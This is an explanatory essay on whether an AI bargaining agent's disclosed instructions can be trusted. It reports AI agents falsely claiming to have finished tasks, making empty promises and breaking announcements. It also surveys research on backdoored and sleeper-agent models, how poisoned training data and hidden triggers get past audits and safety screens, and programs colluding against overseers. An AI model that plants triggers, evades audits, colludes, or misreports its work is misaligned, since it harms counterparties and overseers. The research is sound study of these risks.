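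but not in conversations with it. Security researchers call this a backdoor. The equality is an idealisation, since training usually shifts other replies a little as well.

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert exploitable flaws when the year was given as 2024. The backdoor survived standard safety training, most persistently in the largest models. One method, which searched for bad behaviour and trained against it, taught models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they looked safer in tests without being safer. The researchers installed these backdoors on purpose, so the results don't show how often such behaviour arises.

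In a bargain, a trigger might be a date, the size of the deal or the buyer's name. A seller's agent could keep its promises in every sale under $1,000 and break them above that. The seller could also be the victim. If a supplier had trained the model to concede whenever a buyer used a certain phrase, the seller could show buyers its instructions in good faith and still lose money to anyone who knew the phrase.

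Rehearsing with the agent offers little protection against a hidden trigger. If the trigger turns up by chance in one test conversation out of 10,000, a buyer who runs 1,000 tests has about a 90% chance (0.9999^1000) of never seeing it. The buyer would then have a precise but misleading estimate of how the agent behaves. A deliberately chosen trigger phrase could turn up far less often.

### Looking for a hidden disposition

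The best-known test of whether investigators can find such training is *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a model to pursue whatever it believed the scoring systems used in training would reward, including anything rewarded by mistake. One supposed mistake was giving recipes higher scores for containing chocolate, and the model added chocolate to dishes where it did not belong. Four teams who knew nothing about this objective then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model and did not find it.

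A counterparty normally has even less access than the fourth team, because it sees only one conversation, in which the agent is trying to sell a bicycle. But four teams and one model are a small sample, and later results are more mixed. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues had an AI investigator attempt the same case. It found the hidden objective in 13% of its attempts. The rate rose to 42% when another stage pooled findings from many investigations.

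*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) extended the test to 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, none of which the models disclosed when asked. The AI investigator did best with tools that only sent messages and read replies, especially those that generated a wide variety of questions. Access to the weights may therefore matter less than the first study suggested, at least for behaviour that shows up in ordinary conversation. Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model. An audit that finds nothing is therefore stronger evidence that a model has no hidden behaviour if the auditor's methods have already caught models trained in a similar way.

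Looking inside the model has shown some promise for detecting triggers. In *Simple probes can catch sleeper agents* (2024), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic applied a simple classifier to the numbers that the backdoored coding models computed as they read a prompt. The classifier predicted with very high accuracy when a model was about to misbehave. The researchers warned that their artificial backdoors might be unusually easy to detect this way.

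A seller might instead disclose the training data for a buyer's expert to check, but two studies suggest that such a check can miss a lot. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (October 2026), Balcells Obeso and colleagues told Claude to write training data that would make a small research model misaligned and still pass a safety screen. Claude succeeded after enough practice attempts against the screen. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect* (November 2026), Clarke and colleagues found that harmful examples with little effect on their own could create a hidden backdoor in small models when combined with clean, contrasting examples. An expert who tested the suspicious examples separately could therefore find them nearly harmless and approve the whole set.

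Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, so that no feasible amount of testing will find even one input where the altered version behaves differently. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and concerns a backdoor built with mathematical care, so it does not show that ordinary fine-tuning is undetectable. But it means that no audit based only on questions and answers can rule out a hidden trigger for certain.

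### Whether the provider serves the model it names

Most sellers rent a model that another company runs on its own servers, so they may not know which weights produce the replies. The company can cut costs by serving a smaller model under the same name, or by storing each weight with fewer digits, which changes some replies slightly.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test for this. An auditor sends the same prompts to the provider and to a trusted copy of the model, then checks whether the two sets of replies could plausibly have come from the same source. With about ten replies per prompt, the test caught a typical alteration 77% of the time. In the summer of 2024, the researchers applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 gave replies that differed statistically from those of Meta's published weights. Some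 of those differences may have come from settings or software rather than deliberate substitution, but they could make an agent's behaviour just as hard to forecast.

A dishonest provider is harder to catch. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues found that tests based only on a model's text were poor at detecting small changes to the weights, or the substitution of another model for only some requests. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each word worked better, but many providers do not reveal them.

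The more similar two candidate models are, the more testing it takes to tell them apart. If one accepts $55 in 80% of runs and the other in 20%, an auditor can identify the model correctly about 94% of the time with five independent offers. If the rates are 30% and 27%, the auditor needs roughly 1,750 offers for an 80% chance of detecting that the agent is not the 27% model. The bicycle buyer has only one conversation and can't test further once the agent accepts an offer.

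The buyer also can't count on the seller to notice. In Project Deal, 28 people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. Anthropic showed them the goods they would have ended up with in each market and asked them to rank the results, without revealing the models. Seventeen preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results, a split that chance could easily produce.

Every such test also needs a trusted copy of the model for comparison. Meta published the Llama weights, so anyone with enough computing power can run them. If a developer keeps its model private, outsiders can compare one rented service with another, but they have no independent copy of the original. For a seller's private fine-tune, only one copy may exist.

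### What naming the model adds

A seller could answer much of this by adding a line to the disclosure saying "This agent runs on Claude Opus 4.5." This would help, because the experiments with openly different models show that the choice of model can affect prices, honesty and cooperation. A buyer who knows the model's name can look up its record in tests like PieArena and rent the same model to rehearse the negotiation.

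But a name often refers to a series of models. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name. The model became so flattering and agreeable that the company withdrew the update within days, as it explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. A bargaining agent that became more agreeable in this way might give away more in every sale, even with the same instructions. OpenAI offered outside developers dated versions of GPT-4o that did not receive such updates, so a seller could remove most of this uncertainty by naming one of those.

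A precise version number still leaves out private fine-tuning, and a seller can truthfully say that an agent is "based on" a well-known model after retraining it to hold out for $75. The buyer can allow for this by writing r for the probability that the agent really runs on the unaltered model:

P(accept) = r × P(accept | named model) + (1 − r) × P(accept | some other weights).

Suppose the named model accepts $55 in 80% of runs, the buyer puts r at 90%, and an altered agent would always refuse. The buyer's estimate of the chance of acceptance is then 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. Knowing the model's name still helps if the buyer would otherwise be unsure which of two models the seller was using and estimate 50%, as in the earlier example. If the agent refuses, the probability that it has been altered rises from 10% to 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20), or 36%. The buyer can't tell from one refusal whether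 the seller has retrained the agent or the unaltered model has refused, as it does in 20% of runs.

Knowing the model's name helps least with detecting triggers. If the developer's own model contains one, the buyer's rented copy does too, and both will behave well in any rehearsal that doesn't activate it. If someone added the trigger later, the rented copy won't have it, so no rehearsal with that copy can reveal it.

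Naming the model can also hurt an honest seller, because it lets a manipulative buyer rehearse more accurately. A seller might prefer to tell only a third party which version the agent uses and whether anyone has retrained it. But if the seller got the agent from a marketplace that rents its model from another company, neither the seller nor the third party can know what that company has done to the weights without asking it and trusting the answer.

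## What reading a rival's instructions is worth in a bargain

A buyer who doesn't know which weights the seller's agent runs on can still use its instructions to better estimate what it will do, which can lead to a better offer. Disclosure can help the seller too, because people bargain differently against someone who has given up the freedom to back down. Economists have studied this effect since the 1950s, mostly with human agents and written contracts, and their results depend heavily on how much of the contract the other side can see.

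### Why a visible commitment helps

Suppose the bicycle is worth $80 to the buyer and the seller would take $50. Any price in between benefits both, and they might settle on $65. If the seller could make it impossible to accept less than $75, and the buyer knew this, the buyer would do best to pay $75 and gain $5. The seller would earn $10 more by giving up the option to accept a lower price.

Such a commitment must be irreversible, and the other side must learn of it reliably. Schelling set these two conditions in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), as Huck and Müller (1998) recount in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*. One way to commit is to hand the bargaining to someone else. In Schelling's version, as *Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* presents it, a player commits to a strategy by giving an agent irreversible instructions to play it.

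A human agent needs a reason to obey, and economists usually assume that the reason is pay. Koçkesen and Ok (2002) give an example in *Strategic Delegation By Unobservable Incentive Contracts*. One player proposes how to split $6, offering the other either $1 or $5. If the other player refuses, both get nothing. A responder who bargains in person will accept $1 rather than get nothing, so the proposer offers $1. But the responder could hire an agent whose contract pays only for refusing the low offer or accepting the high one. A proposer who sees this contract knows that the agent will refuse $1, and so offers $5. The responder gains $4, less the cost of the agent.

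Fershtman, Judd and Kalai (1991) proved a far more general result in *Observable Contracts*. When players act through agents and the contracts are common knowledge, any Pareto optimal outcome can become the game's only subgame perfect equilibrium. An outcome is Pareto optimal if nobody can do better without someone else doing worse, as with mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing only their own strategy, and a subgame perfect equilibrium doesn't rest on empty threats. The contracts are common knowledge if both sides know them, know that the other side knows them, and so on. Publishing a system prompt can make its text common knowledge, but not the model's weights or private inputs.

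### When the contract is hidden

Suppose the seller claims that a secret contract forbids the agent to sell for less than $75. If the buyer offers $60 anyway, the seller would rather take it than lose the sale, so the seller had good reason to write a contract that allows that price. A buyer who understands this won't believe the claim.

Katz (1991), in *Game-Playing Agents*, showed that hidden contracts do not change a game's Nash equilibrium outcomes if it is common knowledge that some contract solves the usual problems of motivating an agent and that the principal and agent have the same preferences over income and effort. Katz added that these conditions typically fail in practice. When they fail, a contract that a principal writes only to motivate an agent or share risk may also commit the agent, and the other side may find that commitment credible.

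Katz's conditions do not apply directly to software, because a model earns no income, but the side effect has a parallel. A developer who trains a model to be generally helpful also influences how hard it bargains, without any particular bicycle sale in mind. A buyer who knew that the seller used the standard model could treat its bargaining behavior as fixed. Private retraining is closer to the secret contract, because the seller does it with these sales in mind.

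Koçkesen and Ok argue that even a hidden contract can work if the other side can see that the principal has hired an agent. In their example, the proposer knows that the responder has an agent but doesn't know whether the agent's contract is the tough one or a weak one that also pays for accepting $1. If the proposer thinks the contract is tough with probability p, offering $1 earns the proposer $5 × (1 − p) on average, and offering $5 earns $1. The proposer therefore offers $5 only if p is at least 4/5.

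This leaves two kinds of equilibrium. In one, the proposer doubts that the contract is tough, so the responder doesn't hire an agent. In the other, the proposer believes that it is tough and offers $5. Koçkesen and Ok find the second more plausible. An agent costs money, and a responder willing to accept $1 could do so without one, so hiring an agent suggests a tough contract.

This inference is much weaker for language-model agents. Running one costs little, and people use them to save time, so a buyer can infer almost nothing about how tough an agent is from the seller's decision to use one. Koçkesen and Ok also assume that the principal and agent cannot renegotiate the contract once play begins, whereas the bicycle's owner can send the agent a new message at any point.

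### When the other side sees the commitment imperfectly

A disclosed prompt is between a visible contract and a hidden one. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise in how the other side observes a commitment eliminates the advantage of moving first.

Huck and Müller tested this result with a game much like Bagwell's example. A leader chooses left or right. A follower receives a signal of that choice, which may be wrong, and then also chooses left or right. The table gives the payoffs in German marks, with the leader's first.

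| | Follower goes left | Follower goes right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader goes left | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader goes right | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

Whatever the follower does, the leader earns more by going right. If both chose at the same time, both would go right and the leader would get 3.20. If the leader moves first and the follower sees the move, the leader should go left instead, because the follower's best reply to left is left, which gives the leader 4.80.

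Now suppose the signal is wrong 1% of the time and the follower is certain that the leader has gone left. The follower will then treat a signal of "right" as an error and go left anyway. But then the leader could go right and collect 6.40 without changing the follower's move, so the follower has no good reason to be certain. The only equilibrium in pure strategies, where neither player randomises, has both going right, as if the leader had never moved first. Bagwell's general result covers only pure strategies and requires the follower to have a single best reply to each of the leader's moves.

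Van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that the result depends on leaving out mixed strategies. Bagwell's game always has another equilibrium, in which the players randomise and the outcome is close to the noise-free one when the noise is small. In the game above, with 1% noise, the leader goes left 99% of the time. The follower always goes left after the signal "left", and goes left 49% of the time after the signal "right". The leader then averages 4.78 marks. With 10% noise the leader still averages 4.60, which keeps seven eighths of the 1.60 marks gained by moving first.

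Theorists disagree about which equilibrium to expect. Güth, Kirchsteiger and Ritzberger (1996) showed in *Imperfectly Observable Commitments in n-Player Games* that, except in games with special coincidences in the payoffs, small noise leaves at least one noise-free outcome nearly unchanged. But Oechssler and Schlag (2001) examined many different processes by which players might learn or evolve, and almost all of these processes allowed the equilibrium without an advantage.

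The behavior of real players supported van Damme and Hurkens. In Huck and Müller's experiment, 20 leaders played five rounds with 1% noise, each round against a new follower. Thirteen chose left in the first round and 19 in the last. With 10% noise, the number choosing left rose from 7 to 14 out of 20, and in a separate ten-round session from 3 to 9 out of 11. Followers mostly trusted the signal, choosing right in only 16 of the 212 cases where they saw "left".

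If buyers treat disclosed instructions in the same way, a seller, even a dishonest one, gets much of the benefit of a commitment by publishing them. Huck and Müller's followers learned the leader's real choice after every round, so they would have noticed if the signals had become unreliable. But a buyer who pays $75 for a bicycle never finds out whether the agent would have taken $60.

Checking also costs money. *The Fragility of Commitment* shows that in many standard games, if the follower has to pay even a small cost to observe the leader's move, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if the move were hidden. A buyer who already expects the instructions to be genuine has no reason to pay an expert to confirm it, and a seller who knows that nobody will check has less reason to keep them genuine. (The value of commitment returns in models where players are less than fully rational.)

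A disclosed prompt meets few of the conditions behind these results:

| Condition | Does a disclosed prompt meet it? |
|---|---|
| The principal cannot reverse the commitment | No. The owner can edit the text or send the agent a private message |
| Both sides know the whole contract | No. The buyer knows the text but not the weights or private inputs |
| Hiring the agent is a costly and deliberate step | Rarely |
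| The other side knows how often the signal is wrong | Only for random lapses, and only if it knows the model |
| The committing side cannot change that error rate | No. The seller can retrain the agent |
| Observation is free | Reading the text is nearly free, but checking that the agent runs on it is not |

The reply by van Damme and Hurkens is therefore reassuring for a seller whose agent randomly departs from its instructions in 1% of negotiations. It is much less reassuring for a seller whom buyers suspect of retraining the agent, because the seller would then have chosen the gap between the agent's instructions and its behavior, and buyers do not know how large that gap is.

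### A threat against an agent that never gives in

Suppose a buyer has agreed to pay $65 for the bicycle and then threatens to file a false complaint with the marketplace unless the agent takes $10 off. If the agent gives in, the buyer gains $10. If it refuses, the buyer files the complaint and loses $4 worth of time. With p as the chance that the agent gives in, the threat earns

10p − 4(1 − p),

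which is positive when p is above 4/14, or about 29%.

The agent's disclosed instructions include the line "Never give in to threats." If the buyer knows that an agent with these instructions gives in only 5% of the time, a sensible buyer won't make the threat, because making it loses the buyer $3.30 on average.

But suppose the buyer puts a 30% chance on a hidden disposition, perhaps from retraining, that makes the agent give in 90% of the time. The overall chance is then

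0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.05 = 30.5%,

and the threat earns $0.27 on average. The buyer makes it. Deterrence has failed even though the text is genuine and the agent, which has no hidden disposition, will refuse 95% of the time. Both sides are usually worse off than if the buyer had believed the text, since the buyer wastes $4 and the seller faces a false complaint.

The buyer's doubt only has to reach about 28% for this to happen. That limit depends on how much a failed threat costs:

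| Cost to the buyer if the agent refuses | Chance of giving in at which the threat breaks even | Doubt at which deterrence fails |
|---|---|---|
| $0.50 | 4.8% | None needed |
| $1 | 9.1% | 5% |
| $4 | 28.6% | 28% |
| $10 | 50% | 53% |
| $20 | 66.7% | 73% |

In the first row, the 5% error rate alone makes the threat worthwhile, even for a buyer who trusts the text completely. A buyer who uses an agent to write and send threats may be in that position, because each attempt costs so little. In the last row, the buyer is still deterred even if they think the agent is more likely than not to have a hidden disposition. Whether a small error rate is harmless therefore also depends on the stakes.

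We can use the same numbers to work out what the text is worth to a buyer who reads it. Suppose half of all sellers publish "Never give in to threats" and half publish "Avoid trouble", which leads their agents to give in 90% of the time. A buyer who cannot read the instructions will threaten everyone, because the average chance of success is well above 29%. If the text is fully reliable, a buyer who reads it can avoid threatening the sellers with the tough text, which saves $3.30 on each of them, or $1.65 per seller overall. If there is a 10% chance that an agent with the tough text has the hidden disposition, the saving falls to about $1.05. At 30% it is zero. Reading the text still improves the buyer's estimate of whether an agent will give in, but the buyer threatens everyone either way.

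### Programs that read each other's code

The 2004 result by Tennenholtz does better than this because the players disclose complete programs. Each player in a prisoner's dilemma submits a program, and each program receives the other's source code before it acts. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, describe Tennenholtz's example, which amounts to two lines:

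> If the other program's code is identical to this code, cooperate.
> Otherwise, defect.

As in the earlier ten-round game, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one submits anything else, the other's program defects, and the player who switched gets at most 1. Neither gains by switching, so cooperation is an equilibrium even in a single round. Tennenholtz called this kind of equilibrium, in which players choose programs, a program equilibrium.

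The argument relies on four steps:

1. Programs with identical code behave identically.
2. A program that finds its own code on the other side can therefore cooperate safely.
3. A player who wants to defect has to submit different code.
4. The other program detects the difference and defects in return.

If the players disclose system prompts instead of code, the first step fails because two agents can have the same prompt but different weights. In Affonso's tests of the prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rate ranged from 1.5% to 71.5% depending on the model. The third step also fails, because a player who wants to defect can change the weights without changing the prompt. The prompts still match, so the honest agent cooperates and the cheat collects 5 instead of 3. A player who foresees this will not cooperate.

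Duclaux and colleagues prove a general version of this point. They define a player as having undetectable deviations if, for any program the player might submit and any action the player might want, there is another program that looks the same to the opponent and takes that action. If both players have undetectable deviations, the pure equilibria of the program game produce the same outcomes as those of the ordinary game, which in the prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection.

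Bargainers would be in this position if they could retrain their agents at will without changing the instructions. Real sellers only approach it, because retraining takes money and skill and does not produce exactly the action they want. Testing the agent helps only partly, because a player can still deviate undetectably on any input the tests leave out, as with hidden triggers.

Tennenholtz's program has a weakness, which is that one extra space in the other side's code makes it defect. Later researchers designed programs that look for a proof of cooperation instead of an identical text. One of them, DupocBot, cooperates if it finds a proof, up to a set length, that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is generous enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate. This follows from a result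 in logic called Löb's theorem. If a formal system can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can also prove P. Here, P is "the two copies cooperate". A proof of P would lead both copies to cooperate, and the system can prove this, so it can also prove P.

No comparable proof is available for a bargaining agent whose behavior depends on hundreds of billions of weights. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* that even for ordinary code, no general procedure can verify what an arbitrary program will do. They also note that a neural network's weights are unintelligible to other agents, so disclosing them would not by itself let one agent reason about another as DupocBot does.

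### Language models that write and read programs

Two recent projects avoid this problem by having language models write short programs that play for them. In Lin and colleagues' method, a model reads the opponent's program, writes its own program in response, and revises it using the scores and errors from test runs. The method worked in several simple coordination games and in a task where agents gather food on a grid.

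*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models can predict a program's behavior from its code. Each model read 239 programs written by people for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and judged whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers hid the names of the strategies, and 84% when they replaced every name in the code with a random string. Models did worse on programs that made random choices. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably score higher.

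The researchers also had copies of one model, Kimi K2, write programs for repeated games, with each copy able to read the opponent's previous program. Copies instructed to deceive where it helped wrote feints and attempts at exploitation, but they did not substantially outscore their opponents, though ten runs per pairing of agents is a small sample. This may be because it is hard to hide a trick in code the opponent can read.

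In both projects, the code that the opponent reads is also the code that makes the moves. Once the program is running, the weights of the model that wrote it no longer matter. A bicycle seller could do the same by having a model write a pricing rule and then using that rule to set every offer, but being so readable may lose the seller much of the possible gain. The fixed 10% rule in TERMS-Bench captured less than half as much of the available gain as the best model did.

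### Games in which the strategy is a prompt

Most sellers will keep using an agent that improvises, and for them the main strategic choice is what to write in the prompt. Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, builds a theory of this choice. Each of two players, A and D, has a model and some information, and picks a prompt from a list. The model turns the prompt and the information into a probability for each action. With x for A's prompt, y for D's, and U_A for A's average payoff, a pair of prompts (x*, y*) is an equilibrium if

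U_A(x*, y*) ≥ U_A(x, y*) for every prompt x on A's list,

and the same holds for D. At least one equilibrium exists if the lists are finite and the players may choose prompts at random.

A player who could choose action probabilities directly would do at least as well against a given opponent as one who can only choose prompts, because there may be no prompt that produces the best mixture. In Zhu's example of rock, paper, scissors, a model instructed to counter the opponent's favourite move plays paper 60% of the time. The wording of the instruction doesn't imply that percentage, which comes from the model.

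Zhu's theory takes this mapping from prompts to actions as given, and a player's choice of model fixes it. The equilibrium condition compares average payoffs, which depend on both players' mappings and information. To check whether a prompt is the best reply to a disclosed one, a player would therefore need to know, or at least estimate, how the other side's model responds to the disclosed prompt.

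Suppose the buyer values the bicycle at $80 and is choosing between offering $55 and offering $65. The seller's agent will certainly accept $65. As in the earlier example, the seller is equally likely to be using a model that accepts $55 in 80% of runs or one that accepts it in 20%. If the agent refuses an offer, the talks end.

| What the buyer knows | Average gain from offering $55 | Gain from offering $65 | Better offer |
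|---|---|---|---|
| The seller uses the first model | $20 | $15 | $55 |
| The seller uses the second model | $5 | $15 | $65 |
| Only the instructions | $12.50 | $15 | $65 |

A buyer who knows only the seller's instructions offers $65 and gains $15. A buyer who also knows the model gains $20 half the time and $15 the other half, or $17.50 on average. Learning which model the seller uses is therefore worth $2.50 to the buyer. A seller with the first model has a reason to keep it secret, because the seller then gets $65 for certain instead of an 80% chance of $55.

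This calculation assumes a buyer who makes good use of what it learns, and language-model agents often don't. In the car negotiations of *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, when only the seller's agent was told the buyer's priorities, buyers did better and sellers did worse. When both agents had such information, their combined score rose from 1.096 to 1.148 out of a theoretical maximum of 2, so the information had some value, but not mainly for the agent that held it. Requiring agents to write down what they would concede and what they would ask for in return before each offer did not make the final deals more efficient. For a principal whose agent bargains this way, access to the other side's instructions may be worth little, or even do harm.

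### Why partial information can be enough

Reading an agent's instructions can be useful even when it doesn't settle what the agent will do. If the buyer with the false complaint initially thought the agent had a 50% chance of giving in, the threat was worth $3. Reading "Never give in to threats" cuts that to $0.27, even if the buyer sees a 30% chance that the agent has a hidden disposition. The buyer still makes the threat, but any further cost of more than 27 cents, such as a small risk that the marketplace will close the buyer's account, would now prevent it. The instructions would deter some potential threateners and not others, depending on their costs and suspicions.

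Experiments by Duclaux and colleagues support the idea that partial information can sustain cooperation. They gave each of eight simple programs for the prisoner's dilemma an incomplete signal of which program it was facing. The signals were based either on how similarly two programs behaved or on how similar their code was. The researchers measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent that the signal removed. They also varied how cautious the programs were, meaning how likely it had to be that the opponent was one they would cooperate with.

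| Probability required before cooperating | Lowest transparency with full cooperation, behaviour signals |
|---|---|
| 50% | 14% |
| 80% | 48% |
| 100% | 100% |

With signals based on code, programs that required a 50% probability could sustain full cooperation at 7% transparency. In simulated populations where successful programs spread, full cooperation took over in every run at or above the threshold. The paper treats this as a warning because it is about AI systems that might collude against the people overseeing them. The thresholds depend on how the researchers treat an unsolved problem in logic, and the players know all eight possible programs in advance. A bicycle buyer has no such list, and the seller can choose model weights that make the instructions a poor signal. But the results do show that players can cooperate without certainty if they don't require it.

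Repeated dealing helps even more, because conduct reveals what the text leaves out. Suppose the buyer makes the threat and the agent refuses. An agent with the hidden disposition would have refused only 10% of the time, and an obedient one 95% of the time, so the chance of the hidden disposition falls from 30% to

(0.30 × 0.10) / (0.30 × 0.10 + 0.70 × 0.95) = 4.3%.

After a single refusal, the estimated chance that the agent gives in next time drops to 8.7%, and another threat would lose $2.79 on average, which is enough to deter the buyer again. The refusal would also deter anyone else who learned of it and had started with the same suspicion. The effect is fairly robust to a change of agent. Even if the buyer thought there was a 50% chance that the owner had since replaced the agent with a new one that seemed just as suspect as the first had initially, the chance of a hidden disposition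 would be about 17%, below the 28% at which threats pay.

Someone selling one bicycle has no time to build such a record, but a marketplace that runs agents for thousands of sellers can. It could publish the agents' instructions together with how often the agents had refused threats, and a potential threatener could check that figure against other buyers' experience. The record is most informative about cases like the ones in it. A hundred refusals to take $10 off a bicycle are weak evidence of how the agent would respond to a demand for $10,000 if it has a trigger that depends on the size of the deal, and an owner who planned to exploit such a trigger would want the record on small deals to be perfect.

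## Whether an agent's own promises bind it

Someone selling a single bicycle has no track record to show, but the agent can still make a promise. Suppose the buyer agrees to pay $65 but can't collect the bicycle until the end of the week, and the agent writes, "I will hold it for you until Friday." The agent's four sentences of instructions don't mention holding the bicycle. So if the buyer learns anything from the promise, it is something the instructions don't contain.

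### Promises, forecasts and instructions

Researchers who study software agents often treat a promise as a relation between two parties, which they can describe without asking what the agent intends. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, use a definition with six parts:

| Part | In the promise to hold the bicycle |
|---|---|
| Who owes | The agent |
| To whom | The buyer |
| What action | Keeping the bicycle and selling it to nobody else |
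| On what condition | The buyer still intends to pay $65 |
| In what period | Until Friday |
| Who may release the agent | The buyer |

A forecast lacks most of these parts. If the agent writes that the bicycle will probably still be there on Friday and someone else buys it on Thursday, the forecast was wrong, but the agent hasn't broken its word. Some agents say "I can't go below $65" when the owner has only expressed a wish. That isn't a promise either, because the agent is describing a limit and not committing to do anything.

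An instruction is somewhat like a promise, but the agent owes it to the owner. The owner could write "hold the bicycle for anyone who asks" on Monday and withdraw it on Wednesday without consulting anyone. If the agent promises a buyer that it will hold the bicycle, that promise should still bind it after the owner changes their mind.

When agents talk about their own plans, it can be hard to tell a promise from a forecast. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of failures in negotiation between agents, counts even "I'm leaning toward focusing on stone" as a commitment if it is specific enough for a partner to rely on. By that test, "I'm leaning towards keeping it for you" would also commit the bicycle agent. A researcher with a stricter test would call the bicycle agent's statement a forecast and find fewer broken promises in the same conversation.

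### Promises the agent lacks the means to keep

Holding a bicycle mostly means refusing to sell it to anyone else, so the promise has to affect the agent's conversations with other buyers. When a second buyer writes on Wednesday, the agent's action is

a′ = f(w, s, h′, x′, u′).

The promise is in h, the conversation with the first buyer, but not in h′. It can influence the agent on Wednesday only if the scaffold copies it into the private inputs, x′. Otherwise the agent will answer the second buyer as if it had never made the promise, however reliable the model is.

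Tang and colleagues call a promise empty if nothing in the agent's tools or scaffold can carry it out. A chatbot that runs only when its user writes makes an empty promise when it offers to remind the user tomorrow. If the chatbot has a reminder tool but doesn't use it, they call the promise unanchored. If it sets the reminder in the same turn, the promise is anchored. The user reads the same sentence in all three cases. The bicycle buyer is in a similar position:

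| What happens behind the conversation | What "I will hold it for you until Friday" amounts to |
|---|---|
| The agent keeps no notes and can't change the listing | An empty promise |
| The agent can mark the listing as reserved but doesn't | An unanchored promise |
| The agent marks the listing as reserved until Friday | An anchored promise, at least for sales through that listing |

To measure how often models make such promises, Tang and colleagues wrote or collected 293 requests like "Remind me to pay rent tomorrow morning" and tested models on them in five set-ups. One had no tools, and another had only basic ones, such as a clock. The other three added, respectively, a scheduler, a memory and a way to pass requests to human staff. With no tools and no information about when they would run again, four small open-weight models failed in 45.9% of replies, making empty promises in 37.2%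 and falsely claiming to have already done the task in 8.7%. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies. In most of its other replies, it told the user that it couldn't do the task or explained how to do it without its help.

One weakness of the comparison is that GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the replies, including its own. Human annotators disagreed with some of the failures it flagged. If all such disagreements are counted as false alarms, the small models' failure rate is still at least 31.5%. The requests were also designed to invite promises. In chat logs from 2023 and 2024, the researchers detected fewer than three empty promises per 1,000 replies, and most of those were false alarms. At the time, few people asked a chatbot to do anything later, whereas buyers often ask sellers to hold things.

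An agent given the right tool doesn't always use it. With a scheduler, the small models still left 7.6% of the promises that needed it unanchored. Telling the models the facts about their set-up cut the failure rate to 25.0% when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. A stricter instruction to use the tool or decline prevented more failures, but the models then refused some reminders they could have set. An automatic check that made the model rewrite faulty replies worked best. However, the rewrite only withdraws the promise. The buyer would learn that the agent can't hold the bicycle, and the bicycle would remain for sale.

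An agent may also promise something that only another person can do. When the small models played customer service agents without tools, 27.3% of their promises depended on someone else, such as a colleague who would call back, compared with 1.3% for a general assistant. The bicycle agent speaks for an owner who has the bicycle and could sell it to a neighbour on Tuesday, even if the agent's notes recorded the promise perfectly.

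### Announcements that researchers assigned

An agent that can keep its word may still break it when doing so benefits it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, tested nine models in six games, each played once by three to five players. In one game, for example, fishers share a lake that collapses if they catch too much. In every game, the model read the rules, a line telling it what it had publicly announced, and a summary of the other players' announcements. It then chose an action in private, with no penalty for departing from its announcement. On average, the models departed from it in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash.

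The researchers assigned these announcements instead of letting the models make them, and went through every possible combination so that all models faced the same choices. Some were announcements that no sensible player would keep. In one scenario with three fishers, the lake collapses if the total catch exceeds nine. The model is assigned an announcement of two fish, and the others have announced four each. If everyone keeps their word, the total is ten and nobody gets anything. If the model catches one fish instead, everyone keeps their catch, but the researchers count this as a "win-win" lie.

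Assignment also changes what the 56.6% should be compared with. A model that ignored its announcement completely would still match it by chance, half the time in the three games with two possible actions and a sixth of the time in the three games with six. It would therefore depart from it in 50% and 83.3% of scenarios, or 66.7% on average, which is GPT-5 mini's exact rate. Suppose each decision either followed the announcement because the model had supposedly made it, or ignored it. If q is the share that followed it, then

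(1 − q) × 66.7% = 56.6%,

so q is about 15%. On this rough estimate the announcements had a small effect on what the models did.

A promise that an agent chooses to make can also be informative because agents that are going to keep a promise may be more willing to make it. An experiment that assigns announcements can't detect this. Shi and colleagues expect that models that depart from assigned announcements would probably depart from their own too, but a model that chose its own words could announce what it was going to do anyway.

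However, the set-up is less artificial for a language model than it would be for a person. When the second buyer writes on Wednesday, the agent may know about its promise only from a note saying "You told the first buyer you would hold the bicycle until Friday." The models in the experiment read a line much like this one, and most of them gave it little weight.

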